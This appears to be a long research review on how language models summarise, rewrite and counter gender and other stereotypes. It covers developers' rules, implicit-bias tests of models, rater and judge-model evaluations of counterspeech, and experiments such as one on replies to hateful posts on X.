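Summaries leave things out, so they can mislead without containing a false sentence. If a politician says that women are bad at science, the summary "she discussed women's representation in science" hides the most newsworthy part, while "she said that women are bad at science" reports the claim without endorsing it. Language models may need explicit instructions to be this blunt. *CLEAR* (2025), which examines how models rewrite arguments, cites evidence that model-written text tends to be more positive than human writing and warns that this tendency could turn an argument against something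 into an argument for it.

Writers have the least freedom when quoting, because readers assume that words in quotation marks are the speaker's own. A writer who doesn't want to repeat a slur can mark an omission or paraphrase without quotation marks, but can't substitute a politer word inside the quotation.

In fiction, a stereotype may belong to a character or to the narrator, and the author may have included it to criticise it. If a novel is about a girl whose teacher tells her that women are bad at science, the teacher's remark has to stay. *PowerTransformer* (2020) edits stories without regard to the plot, changing verbs so that characters seem more or less active. For example, it aims to turn "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" into "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". On test sentences it reached the intended level of activity 86% of the time, with a meaning score of 0.96 out of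 1. Yet it also changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class", so a story about how Allie caught up would no longer make sense. The paper includes this among examples of edits that barely alter the meaning.

The same program revised the narration about female characters in a collection of 767 film scripts. The men had been more active than the women, and the revision reversed this. That more than corrects the imbalance across the collection, but some of those women were presumably passive for a reason. A screenwriter could use the program's suggestions on a draft, but presenting a revised version of a finished script as the original would misreport the film.

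### Developers' rules

Developers' published rules mostly support rendering other people's text faithfully. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view. Its examples of performative assertions include persuasive essays and role-play. An accurate translation of a sexist remark also seems performative, so Claude wouldn't be lying by producing one.

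Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not produce deceptive summaries, or create false impressions through "selective emphasis" or "technically true statements". A sanitised summary creates a false impression if a reader takes it for a faithful one. On political and social topics, they want Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible. A model might apply this preference to a speaker's language and tone it down, but it can follow both rules by using neutral terms in its own sentences and leaving the speaker's words alone.

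OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 edition. They prohibit hateful content directed at protected groups but allow a model to transform several kinds of sensitive material that it wouldn't write from scratch. This allowance matters for translators and moderators, who have to work with text they wouldn't write themselves.

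OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can infer the right tone from context, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for a "more professional" version of an email is asking for a change of tone, and the model should point out any change it makes to the claims. OpenAI describes the Spec partly as a target and says its models don't yet follow it perfectly.

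### Whether models act on what they say

Most chatbots will agree that "women are bad at science" is a stereotype, but they may still make the association when they choose a pronoun or invent a character. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025 under a different title. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task mentioned earlier. Speed means little for a language model, so they gave the model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and asked it to write one of them next to each word in a list.

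For gender and science, the score is

bias = (science words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) + (arts words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall association. Suppose a model assigns Ben seven science words and two arts words, and Julia one science word and six arts words. The score is then 7/9 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.63.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models that did well on ordinary bias tests and found widespread stereotyped associations, including between gender and science. In a second test, the models made stereotyped choices when assigning tasks to two people. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same pattern in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which showed little stereotyping when asked directly and much more when asked indirectly. Models can sometimes identify such bias afterwards. In *Could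 you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced stereotyped associations and, after a follow-up prompt, immediately pointed out the bias in them.

Like StereoSet, the word test forces a choice, so a person who knew the stereotype but rejected it might still put "physics" next to Ben. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view that implicit bias, even in people, reflects patterns in their surroundings rather than deep personal prejudice. The scores therefore don't show that models believe the stereotypes. The choices between people are more worrying because they can affect someone regardless of what produced them.

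Newer results suggest that the gap depends heavily on the task. The 2026 paper finds that letting models reason before they answer reduces implicit bias only in some cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 stereotyped far more when it made decisions about people than when it answered questions about plausibility.

A model's preference for a stereotype can also change with the language. *Lost in Translation* (October 2026) tested one item in eight languages. Every model strongly preferred the stereotype in English. After translation, the model Aya-23 still preferred it in Chinese (0.88, where 0.5 means no preference) but leaned the other way in Spanish (0.32). Averaging over many such items can make a model look unbiased because strong preferences in opposite directions partly cancel out.

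A developer who wants to know whether a rewriting system treats groups alike should therefore test its rewrites instead of asking it for its opinion of stereotypes. For example, the developer can submit "Allie was failing science class" and "Alan was failing science class" and check whether both rewrites still describe the student as failing.

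## What raters and automatic scores reward

A moderator could answer a stereotype with "That's a sexist stereotype, and it's wrong" or "Plenty of people are bad at science, whatever their gender." Four studies in which people judged replies to stereotypes reached different conclusions about which reply is better. The results show only which replies people expect to work, because none of the raters reported a change in their own beliefs.

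| Study | Raters | Replies | Question | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaway and colleagues | Crowd workers acting as moderators, three per item | Five template replies for each of 227 pairs of a text and a stereotype | Which reply is most effective, and which comes second? | Broadening universals | Counter-examples |
| Mun and colleagues | Crowd workers acting as moderators | 60 replies by the researchers, six for each of ten stereotypes | Which reply is most convincing, and which comes second? | Broadening (first choices), other qualities (both choices combined) | Denouncing (first choices) |
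| Fraser and colleagues | The four authors | ChatGPT's replies of eleven kinds to 18 stereotypes | How good is this response from a bystander's point of view? (−1 to 1) | Warning of consequences, empathy, denouncing | Humour, counter-examples |
| Nejadgholi and colleagues | 75 US adults (38 women, 37 men) | 185 of ChatGPT's replies, of ten kinds, to 20 gender stereotypes | How effectively could this challenge gender stereotypes on social media? (−1 to 1) | Counter-facts, broadening universals | Humour |

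Some raters picked their favourite replies, while others scored each reply separately. A reply that everyone finds decent but nobody likes best would get no votes under the first method and a good score under the second. The rankings also differ in how strong a conclusion they support. Allaway and colleagues collected about 680 judgements for each version of their task but ran no significance tests, because they wanted to explore a range of replies rather than find a winner. Small gaps in their ranking are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

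Broadening universals have the most consistent record. They did well in three of the studies, and Fraser's raters gave them a weakly positive score, though the raters sometimes found them too generic. The label covers different kinds of replies. Allaway's program wrote sentences like "Lots of people can be sex objects", while Mun's reply to "women are shallow" was that women have all sorts of personalities and "we cannot characterize them all as shallow". None of Mun's workers chose a broadening universal for the stereotype about feminists.

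Counter-examples had a more mixed record, coming third in *Beyond Denouncing Hate* when first and second choices were combined. The researchers wrote those examples by hand, so the examples had no errors such as calling Ryan Reynolds Ethiopian. But errors don't fully explain the poor result in Allaway's study, because the order of popularity stayed the same after the team excluded replies that workers had marked as incorrect. Fraser's raters objected to counter-examples in general because readers can easily dismiss one as an exception.

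The best kind of reply also depends on the stereotype. Fraser and colleagues rated critical questions about average overall but found them effective against rules such as "women should be nice". They preferred empathy when the stereotype was positive, because sympathising with a very negative view seemed inappropriate. Counter-facts oddly did better against stereotypes with some statistical basis than against baseless ones. The very poor score for the inflated figure about Muslims and terrorism, discussed earlier, probably contributed, since one bad reply can change the result when there are only a few stereotypes of each type.

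### The conflict over denouncing

Fraser's raters put denouncing among the three best kinds. They thought it worked by naming and shaming, since most people don't like to think of themselves as racist or sexist. Mun's workers made denouncing their first choice less often than any other kind.

The raters are one likely cause. The four researchers who rated the replies in 2023 also ran Nejadgholi's study, which used the same prompts and ChatGPT but had the public rate the replies. Denouncing got a negative average score. Women rated it 0.26 points higher than men did, on a scale from −1 to 1, and all four of the original raters were women. They had also spent months thinking about stereotypes, and may have had more patience with denunciations than the average reader.

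The stereotypes also differed between these two studies. The earlier set included rules, and denouncing scored better against rules than against descriptions. Nejadgholi and colleagues used only negative descriptions, so the drop can't be entirely due to the raters.

Mun's result probably has more to do with the alternatives workers were offered. In the published replies to "women are shallow", the five alternatives to denouncing all begin with "This statement implies an inaccurate stereotype". Four continue with "because" and a reason, and the fifth explains the stereotype's history. The denouncing reply only calls the remark an inaccurate and hurtful generalisation. Workers were therefore choosing between a denunciation with an argument and one without. Their choice shows that an argument improves a reply in their view, but not that denouncing does harm.

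Who wrote the replies matters for a similar reason. Fraser's raters may have liked denunciations partly because ChatGPT, which wrote them, rarely only denounced. For example, it answered "Black people are less intelligent" by calling the claim a baseless stereotype "that has been repeatedly debunked by research", which also gives a reason to reject it, though a vague one.

Allaway and colleagues tested whether showing workers the implied stereotype changes which replies they prefer. Workers saw only the original text, only the stereotype it implied, or both, and chose from the same replies each time. Denouncing was the second most popular first choice overall, but its share fell when workers could see the stereotype, while the share for broadening universals rose. This makes sense because a denouncing reply such as "All groups of people deserve tolerance" suits almost any offensive post.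 A broadening reply such as "Men can also be sex objects" would puzzle someone who had seen only the original tweet, in which a man compares his luck with women to Brad Pitt's.

The explicitness of the stereotypes can't explain why Mun's and Fraser's studies conflict on denouncing. Mun's workers, who always saw the stereotype, had a low opinion of denouncing, but it did well in Fraser's study, where every stereotype was also explicit.

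Differences in the competing responses seem to best explain Mun's result, and differences in the raters seem to best explain Fraser's, but nobody has varied either factor alone. A simple experiment could help by having the same people rate "That's a sexist stereotype, and it's wrong", the same sentence followed by a reason, and the reason alone. Until someone runs it, a moderator who wants to denounce a remark should probably add a reason.

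Whether raters agree with the stereotype may matter even more. Allaway's workers who said they believed the statement they were answering chose broadening universals more often than the others did, and denouncing and counter-examples less often. These are the people it is most important to persuade, but most rating studies don't identify them.

### Offence and plausibility

Nejadgholi's participants each judged 30 replies, and about 12 people judged each reply. On average, 35.8% of a reply's raters said it could offend someone, and 16.7% said someone would dismiss it as unbelievable or untrue. More than half the raters saw possible offence in 35 of the 185 replies, and more than half found six implausible.

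The 35.8% comes from asking raters whether "anyone" reading the reply might feel hurt or insulted or want to leave the conversation, so it doesn't measure how many people took offence. A rater could say yes to nearly any reply by imagining someone who would react that way. Fraser and colleagues asked whether similar replies were likely to offend some person or group, and found a problem only with jokes. The figure is still useful for comparing replies, since the question was the same each time.

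The comparisons show that compliments can offend. Most raters thought someone might object to a reply that praised women as capable leaders who "can handle their emotions without shedding a tear". The researchers suggest that this reply implied crying was a weakness. No rater saw a problem with a reply that praised women for both emotional intelligence and logical reasoning. The highest offence ratings went to jokes, including one claiming that a husband's failure to fold a fitted sheet proved dominance was not in his DNA.

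Humour also had the lowest score for effectiveness. Counter-facts and broadening universals scored highest, positive qualities and warnings of consequences scored slightly above zero, and the other kinds scored below zero. Replies that seemed offensive or implausible tended to seem less effective, but the correlations were weak (−0.21 for offensiveness and −0.29 for implausibility), accounting for about 4% and 8% of the variation in effectiveness ratings. A reply's effectiveness rating is therefore a poor guide to whether people expect it to offend.

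The ratings are even weaker evidence of truth. The researchers had removed replies of the wrong kind, but not false ones. Raters, who had no reason to look anything up, then scored counter-facts highest, even though Fraser's team had found many errors in similar output.

Ratings varied more with the group in the stereotype than with the rater's gender. Averaged over the ten kinds, the absolute difference was 0.15 points between stereotypes about women and those about men, and 0.10 between female and male raters. The largest differences were these:

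| Kind | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-facts | Higher for stereotypes about women | 0.30 |
| Counter-examples | Higher for stereotypes about women | 0.26 |
| Denouncing | Higher among female raters | 0.26 |
| Humour | Higher among male raters | 0.24 |
| Critical questions | Higher among female raters | 0.22 |
| Warning of consequences | Higher for stereotypes about women | 0.20 |

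Men and women rated the same replies, but the replies to stereotypes about men differed from the replies to stereotypes about women, so a difference in ratings between the two groups of stereotypes could come from the wording of particular replies.

In reply to "women are irrational", ChatGPT cited unnamed studies showing that men and women use similar levels of emotion and reason to make decisions. In reply to "men don't care for others", it claimed that men were more likely than women to give to charity and volunteer. Only the reply about men put one gender above the other, and women were especially likely to find counter-facts about men offensive or implausible. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training data contained more discussion of stereotypes about women. A more careful prompt might have removed much of the difference between the replies about men and women.

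### Overlap with a reference reply

Rating thousands of replies by hand is slow and exposes raters to a lot of hateful text, so many researchers use automatic scores. In *Machines Against Rage*, Bonaldi (2025) separates intrinsic measures, which assess the text itself, from extrinsic measures, which assess what the text achieves. Nearly all automatic scores for counterspeech are intrinsic.

The oldest kind compares a generated reply with one that a person wrote. BLEU counts how many of the generated reply's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and penalises replies that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has m words, the generated reply has c and the reference has r, the usual balanced version of the score is

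ROUGE-L = 2m / (c + r)

Suppose the remark is "women are bad at science" and the reference reply is "Women are not bad at science." The table gives scores for five possible replies. The last column shows what a perfect entailment model should output for each.

| Reply | ROUGE-L | Relation to the remark |
|---|---|---|
| "Women are bad at science." | 0.91 | Entailed |
| "Women are brilliant at science." | 0.73 | Contradicts it |
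| "Plenty of people are bad at science, whatever their gender." | 0.50 | Neutral |
| "How many women scientists have you worked with?" | 0.14 | Neutral |
| "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry." | 0.00 | Neutral |

The stereotype itself gets the best ROUGE-L score, because it differs from the reference only in lacking the word "not". A new generic about women comes second. Replies that take a different approach from the reference score lowest, whatever their merits.

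Bonaldi notes that a single reference is limiting because one hateful message can have several good answers. Adding more references helps, but nobody can write every good reply in advance. To address this, Lin and colleagues added a classifier that estimates whether a text is counterspeech. This avoids penalising a reply for its approach, but a reply can sound like counterspeech and still be false.

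BERTScore compares embeddings rather than exact wording, so it can score "physician" as close to "doctor", but it still measures closeness to the reference. In the experiment by Damo and colleagues, human raters strongly preferred Ministral's replies when the model was given the implied statement and the labels as well as the hateful message. BERTScore was slightly higher when the model was given only the message, at 0.845 against 0.838 in English and 0.660 against 0.652 in Italian. Choosing a system by the higher score would therefore have meant choosing the one raters liked less in both languages.

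Other scores measure one property of a reply without using the reference. Novelty, for instance, is 1 minus the similarity between a reply and the closest text in a comparison set, usually the training data. It can reveal copying, but a reply made of random words would score very high.

### Entailment scores

An entailment model estimates the probabilities that one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Damo and colleagues considered a reply better when the model estimated a higher probability that it contradicted the hateful message.

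This score comes closer to measuring what a counter-statement is for, since a reply that agrees with the remark has failed. But as the table shows, many good replies don't contradict the remark. A question makes no claim, and a broadening universal is designed to be compatible with the stereotype. Marie Curie's prizes don't contradict a generic that allows exceptions. "Women are brilliant at science" does contradict the remark, but so would an invented statistic or an insult to men. Training a model to raise this score would push it towards flat denials and reversed stereotypes.

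The entailment models also make mistakes. When Llamantino, an Italian model, saw only the hateful message, its replies had an average entailment probability of 0.604 and a contradiction probability of 0.070. The entailment model seems to have often misclassified replies on the same subject as agreement. If most of the replies had really supported the hate, the judge models in the same experiment would probably not have given high marks for safety in every condition.

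### Judge models

Judge models, the language models that scored replies in Damo's experiment, can assess several qualities and need no reference. They therefore avoid the crudest errors of the older scores, but their scores may not match people's.

The most thorough recent test comes from Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. They tried three prompt styles with each of 12 open models, which they gave 1,400 human-written replies that experts had already scored. The experts had rated relevance, coherence and aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and suitableness (whether someone could post the reply without editing it) from 1 to 3.

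They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. The experts gave exactly half of the replies the lowest score for suitableness. A model that gave every reply the lowest score would agree with them half the time, but its kappa would be 0. For the scores, Alali and colleagues used a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

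The best result was 0.19, from Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Its rank correlation with the experts was higher, at 0.36, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the replies. If the experts score four replies 1, 1, 2 and 2 and a model scores them 4, 4, 5 and 5, the order matches perfectly even though none of the scores match. Mixtral 8×22B reached a rank correlation of 0.43 on aggressiveness but a kappa of only 0.07. No model's scores beat chance on suitableness, which matters most to a moderator deciding whether to post a reply.

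Some of the disagreement probably reflects the experts' harsh scoring. They gave 95% of these human-written replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, so a more lenient judge would get a low kappa even if it could distinguish good replies from bad. Four of the models gave every reply a 1 in nearly every test. Since 1 is the best score for aggressiveness and the worst for the other qualities, these scores look more like a fault in how the models handled the task than an assessment of the replies.

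Comparing two replies to the same message removes the problem of generous scoring, but agreement stayed low. The best kappa for choosing the more coherent reply was 0.25. It rose to 0.35 when the same model scored each reply separately and the researchers then compared the scores. The experts judged about half of the pairs to be ties, which makes the task harder.

The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. When judging which reply was more coherent, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76, while OLMo's kappa with the experts was 0.21. On suitableness, OLMo's kappa was 0.75 with Qwen and about 0 with the experts.

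Averaging scores from several judge models is a common safeguard against bias, but it only cancels errors that differ from judge to judge. Damo and colleagues averaged the scores of three judge models, two of which had also written some of the replies, to reduce any bias towards a model's own replies. If all the judges overrate long replies with plenty of figures, the average will overrate them too.

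The 12 models are small or old by current standards, and they had to give a score without writing out any reasoning. Alali and colleagues left out closed models because their results are hard to replicate, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-4 correlated better with experts than open models did. Today's best models may well do better still, but a developer should check a model's scores against people's ratings before relying on them.

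Judge models are probably more useful for comparing systems than for approving individual replies. In another experiment that Alali and colleagues describe, a model's ranking of systems correlated strongly with people's preferences. Errors on single replies can cancel out over hundreds of replies, as long as the errors don't all favour the same system, but this doesn't help a moderator who is about to post one reply.

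### An evaluation protocol

Because these measures come apart so easily, an evaluation should score at least five things separately.

| Score | Who decides | Question | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested kind | Two people with a definition and an example of each kind | Is this the kind the prompt asked for, and does it dispute the remark? | Share of all generated replies that pass |
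| Truth | A fact-checker with access to sources | Is each factual claim true, false or impossible to verify? | Share of replies with a false or unverifiable claim |
| Offence | Members of the stereotyped group, members of any other group in the reply, and other readers | Does this offend you? Could it offend someone else? | Separate shares for each question and group of raters |
| Wording | Someone using the checks from the section on wording | Does it generalise about a group, make one group the standard for another, or repeat the stereotype needlessly? | Share of replies with each fault |
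| Expected effect | Readers who don't know which kind the prompt requested | Would this make a bystander less likely to believe the remark? | Average score for each kind, type of stereotype and group of raters |

The reply "Women are better at science than men, as a Harvard study proved" is the right kind of response if the prompt asked for a counter-fact. It fails on truth unless someone can find the study and the study supports the claim. It also fails on wording because it makes a new generalization about women, with men as the standard. Some men may find it offensive. It might still get a good score for expected effect, since it sounds confident and cites a famous university.

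Averaging the five scores would hide a low score for truth. A reply that gets 1 out of 5 for truth and 5 on the other four averages 4.2, which beats an honest reply with 4 on everything. Only replies that are true and dispute the remark should be posted.

The researchers should also report how many replies failed screening before the rating began. Fraser's raters scored only replies that were of the right kind, inoffensive and believable. Humour scored badly even with the offensive jokes excluded. A moderator who uses the same prompt gets the bad replies as well, so scores for only the replies that passed make a system look better than it is.

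Several details of the design could change the ranking:

- **Rivals.** Include a plain denial such as "That's not true" and a bare denunciation, so that readers can see what an argument adds. Keep the length and any opening phrase the same across the other kinds.
- **Raters.** Ask them beforehand how far they agree with the stereotype, and report the results for those who do.
- **Context.** If the remark only implies the stereotype, show some raters the remark alone, because forum readers won't see the implied statement.
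- **Number of replies.** Use several replies of each kind to each stereotype. Otherwise one garbled sentence can sink a good approach.
- **Number of raters.** With 12 raters, an offence rate of 36% for a single reply has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 90 raters, so a small panel can compare kinds of reply but can't certify a particular one.

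A judge model can take over some of the scoring after a trial in which it and human raters score the same sample. The developer should compare their scores on each quality, using both kappa and rank correlation. It also helps to know how well the raters agree with each other, since a judge can't be expected to agree with them much more than that. The judge should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the text. In paired comparisons, it should see each pair in both orders, because some models favour the text in a particular position.

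Alali and colleagues suggest having people review the replies on which judge models disagree. That would save time, but people should also check a random sample of the replies on which the models agree, since the models may have made the same mistake.

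## Whether generated replies change beliefs or behaviour

A moderator who replies to "women are bad at science" with women's share of science degrees presumably hopes to change some readers' minds. Raters can only guess whether such replies will do so. Testing this requires an experiment that compares the beliefs of people who read the replies with the beliefs of people who don't. Svetlana Kiritchenko and three colleagues presented such an experiment in October 2025, in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*.

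### An experiment on readers

Kiritchenko's team analysed data from 1,247 US adults recruited online and randomly assigned to four groups. Everyone read ten short exchanges in the style of social media posts, each with a statement and a reply.

- The **control** group read only about neutral topics such as hiking and pets.
- The **stereotype** group read five neutral exchanges and five in which a stereotype about women got a noncommittal reply, such as "Interesting topic, looking forward to learning more."
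- The **broadening universals** group saw the same five stereotypes, each with a reply meant to say that people of any gender can have the trait.
- The **counter-facts** group saw them with replies that cited facts.

The stereotypes were that women are emotionally unstable, unassertive, dependent, and bad at science and driving. The counter-statements were lightly edited ChatGPT replies from Nejadgholi's rating study.

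Participants then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT). They sorted men's and women's first names, along with words like "salary" and "wedding", using two keys. In one half of the test, women's names shared a key with family words and men's names shared one with career words. In the other half the pairing was the other way round. People who strongly associate women with family should be slower with the second pairing. Each pairing appears in two blocks of trials, so the score is

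D = ½ × [ (C₁ − S₁) / σ₁ + (C₂ − S₂) / σ₂ ]

where S is the average response time with the stereotypical pairing, C is the average with the reversed pairing, and σ is the standard deviation of the response times in the two blocks together. Someone who averages 800 milliseconds with the stereotypical pairing and 950 with the other, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 150/300, or 0.5. Errors add a time penalty.

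The team also asked participants directly about bias, having them rate their agreement with five statements, including one that women are generally less smart than men. Because people may hide such opinions, the team also showed them a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Everyone's list had four harmless items, such as a preference for beer over wine, and half the participants also saw "Men are better leaders than women." The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share of people who agree with the added statement, without revealing anyone's own answer. That estimate was 11%. Using a similar list, the team estimated that 42% agreed that women are better caretakers than men.

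Neither kind of counter-statement significantly affected IAT scores or answers to the direct questions overall. Those answers averaged only 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left little room for improvement. Oddly, bias measured by the list method was lowest in every demographic group among people who had seen the stereotypes with noncommittal replies. Kiritchenko and her colleagues guess that blatant sexism made people suppress their own biases, but the method gives noisy estimates, and the paper reports no significance tests for these differences.

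With roughly 310 people per group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. It would probably have detected a moderate effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

People who had read the counter-statements nevertheless thought them fairly effective at challenging gender stereotypes, rating broadening universals 63 out of 100 on average and counter-facts 64. These ratings were almost unrelated to the raters' own IAT scores (r = −0.02). People who agreed more with the stereotypes on the direct questions rated the replies lower (r = −0.28), so approval came disproportionately from the readers who needed the replies least. A rater with no bias can reasonably think a reply would work on others, but the experiment found no sign that the replies reduced bias in the sample as a whole.

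### The differences by age and gender

The paper's most quoted findings come from dividing the sample into subgroups. The table compares people who read counter-facts with the control group.

| Participants | IAT score after counter-facts | p |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Lower | 0.08 |
| Over 35 | Lower | 0.01 |
| Women over 35 | Lower | 0.03 |
| Men over 35 | Lower | 0.08 |
| Women aged 35 or under | Higher | 0.09 |

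The paper describes all five differences as statistically significant, which implies a threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. At 0.05, the apparent backfire among younger women is not significant.

The subgroup results also come from many tests. Dividing people by gender, by age and by both gives eight subgroups, and comparing each kind of counter-statement with the control in each subgroup gives 16 tests on the IAT alone. If the replies had no effect, one or two of those tests would be expected to fall below 0.10. Five did, but they overlap heavily because the over-35s consist almost entirely of the women and men in the next two rows. A strict correction for 16 tests would require a p-value of about 0.003, and none of the results is close to that. The paper also does not report a test of whether the replies affected older and younger people differently, which is the claim that would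 matter to a platform.

An effect on young women could be real. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading about people in non-traditional roles, such as a female surgeon, made women less likely to see themselves as leaders. Their own result is a reason to run a larger experiment on younger women, but a poor reason to stop showing them counter-facts.

The replies may also have been too weak to test the idea fairly. The broadening universal about science left out the point that men can be bad at science too. The team didn't check the counter-facts, and some look doubtful. One is the claim that studies find no significant difference in emotional stability between men and women. Large personality surveys tend to find that women score somewhat higher on neuroticism, though this doesn't show that women are "emotionally unstable". Another is the claim that women are primary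 or joint breadwinners in 63% of households, which resembles a published estimate for mothers, not for all households.

The test didn't match the replies well either. Someone persuaded that women drive safely has no particular reason to get faster at sorting "salary" with "Emily", and only the replies about science and dependence mentioned work. A measure of beliefs about women's driving, science and assertiveness would have been more likely to detect any change the replies caused.

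### How long changes in implicit bias last

Psychologists have tested much stronger treatments than five short replies. For *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Marini and colleagues, 2014), research teams entered 17 interventions in a contest to reduce white-over-Black preferences on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The organisers tested them on 17,021 non-Black Americans over four rounds, and teams could improve their entries between rounds. Eight of the 17 interventions reduced the preference.

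The most effective intervention was a story in which a white man attacks the reader on their walk home at night and a Black man rescues them. It lowered scores by 0.49 standard deviations compared with no intervention. Asking people to take someone else's perspective or to think about egalitarian values did not work. FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues (2019) reviewed 30 articles in *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* and also judged perspective-taking unfruitful, at least in the short term. This is mildly discouraging for replies like "How would you feel if people assumed you couldn't do your job?"

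The successful entries gave participants instructions for the test itself, which a forum reply can't do. After the rescue story, participants were told that the next task was supposed to confirm that white people are bad and Black people good, and that they should keep the story in mind during it. Other entries told people to think "Black = Good" during the test. Even with these instructions, no intervention consistently changed the racial preferences people reported openly.

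The changes were also brief. In two follow-up studies with more than 6,300 students, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) retested the eight successful interventions, plus a sham one that taught people to fake the test by slowing down and speeding up at the right moments. All nine lowered scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. The table shows three conditions from the smaller study, where the second test came about three days later on average.

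| Condition | IAT score straight afterwards | IAT score at the second test |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Rescue story | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Instructions for faking | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Instructions to fake the Implicit Association Test (IAT) produced the largest drop in scores, though they gave people no reason to think differently about anyone. A lower IAT score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weaker association, let alone a changed belief.

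Individual scores are also unstable. In the same study, people's scores on different occasions correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30, though the interventions and a shortened version of the test may have lowered these correlations. Averages over hundreds of people can still be informative with scores this noisy, but small differences between small subgroups are not very reliable.

It is also unclear how well a gender and career IAT measures sexism. In Kiritchenko's control group, women had higher IAT scores than men (0.55 against 0.42) but agreed less with sexist statements (14 against 22 out of 100). Within each gender, the two measures were uncorrelated. IAT scores may partly reflect what people have seen of family life, whether or not they approve of it.

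The broader literature has the same gaps. Lai and colleagues describe an early count from a meta-analysis led by Patrick Forscher, in which only 22 of 585 experiments checked whether a change in implicit associations outlasted a single session. Nine of the 22 found lasting change, seven didn't, and six had mixed results. Forscher and colleagues published the finished meta-analysis of 492 studies in 2019. It found that most procedures had weak effects on implicit measures and trivial effects on behaviour, and that changes in implicit measures didn't explain the changes in behaviour. Even if a generated reply lowered IAT scores, researchers would therefore still need to test separately whether it changed how people treated women.

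### Stories for children

Children might be easier to influence, since they have had less time to absorb stereotypes. In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes*, Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) read two short, human-written stories to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a science centre. In the stereotypical version, the boys loved maths and grew up to have jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and became writers. The counter-stereotypical version swapped the genders, and the neutral version was about swimming and tennis. The children then took a child-friendly IAT on gender and maths.

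Scores averaged 0.20 after the stereotypical stories, 0.10 after the neutral ones and 0.02 after the counter-stereotypical ones. Scores were clearly lower after the counter-stereotypical stories than after the stereotypical ones (d = −0.49), but the difference from the neutral stories was smaller and not significant (d = −0.21, p = 0.126). More than half of the difference between the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical groups thus came from the stereotypical stories raising scores. The neutral group is also a weak baseline, because Block and colleagues tested those children a few months after the others instead of assigning them at random.

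These results give teachers modest support for choosing a book about a girl who loves maths, or at least for avoiding one in which only boys do. They are less relevant to a forum, where readers see the stereotype before the reply. To test a comparable situation, researchers would need to read children a stereotypical story and then a counter-stereotypical one. The stories in the study had no detectable effect on how much the children themselves identified with maths, and the study didn't measure how long the changes in stereotyping lasted.

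### Replies to hateful posts on X

Changing the person who wrote the remark is harder, as a field experiment shows. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) searched X for slurs and other keywords in June and July 2024 and checked by hand that the posts were hateful. They randomly assigned 2,664 of the people who wrote them to get either no reply or one of four kinds of reply.

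People wrote two of the four kinds of reply as preset messages, and Llama 3 70B generated the other two, tailoring each reply to the post. In each pair, one kind asked for empathy with the people under attack, and the other warned that such posts could damage the author's personal and professional life. Each author got one reply. The researchers then tracked the accounts for two weeks, recording whether the author deleted the post, how many later posts a classifier judged hateful, and how the toxicity of the author's posts changed.

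| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Preset, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Preset, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Generated, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generated, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between the accounts, Bär and colleagues found that the preset warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per user (p = 0.022). Generated empathy replies made users less likely to delete the original post than if they had received no reply (p = 0.035). Users who received a generated warning went on to write an average of 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the preset warning (p = 0.032), and toxicity rose more after generated empathy replies than after preset ones (p = 0.048).

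This is reasonable evidence that the generated replies didn't do much good. The evidence that they did harm is weaker, so the "may" in the paper's title is appropriate. Four of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis had p-values below 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two kinds of warning was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) in an analysis that treated paying subscribers separately.

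Bär and colleagues doubt that low statistical power explains their weak results, because their sample was much larger than those of earlier field experiments that found benefits. But each of the five groups had only about 530 people. If a reply had raised the deletion rate from 7% to 10%, which a platform might care about, an experiment of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting it.

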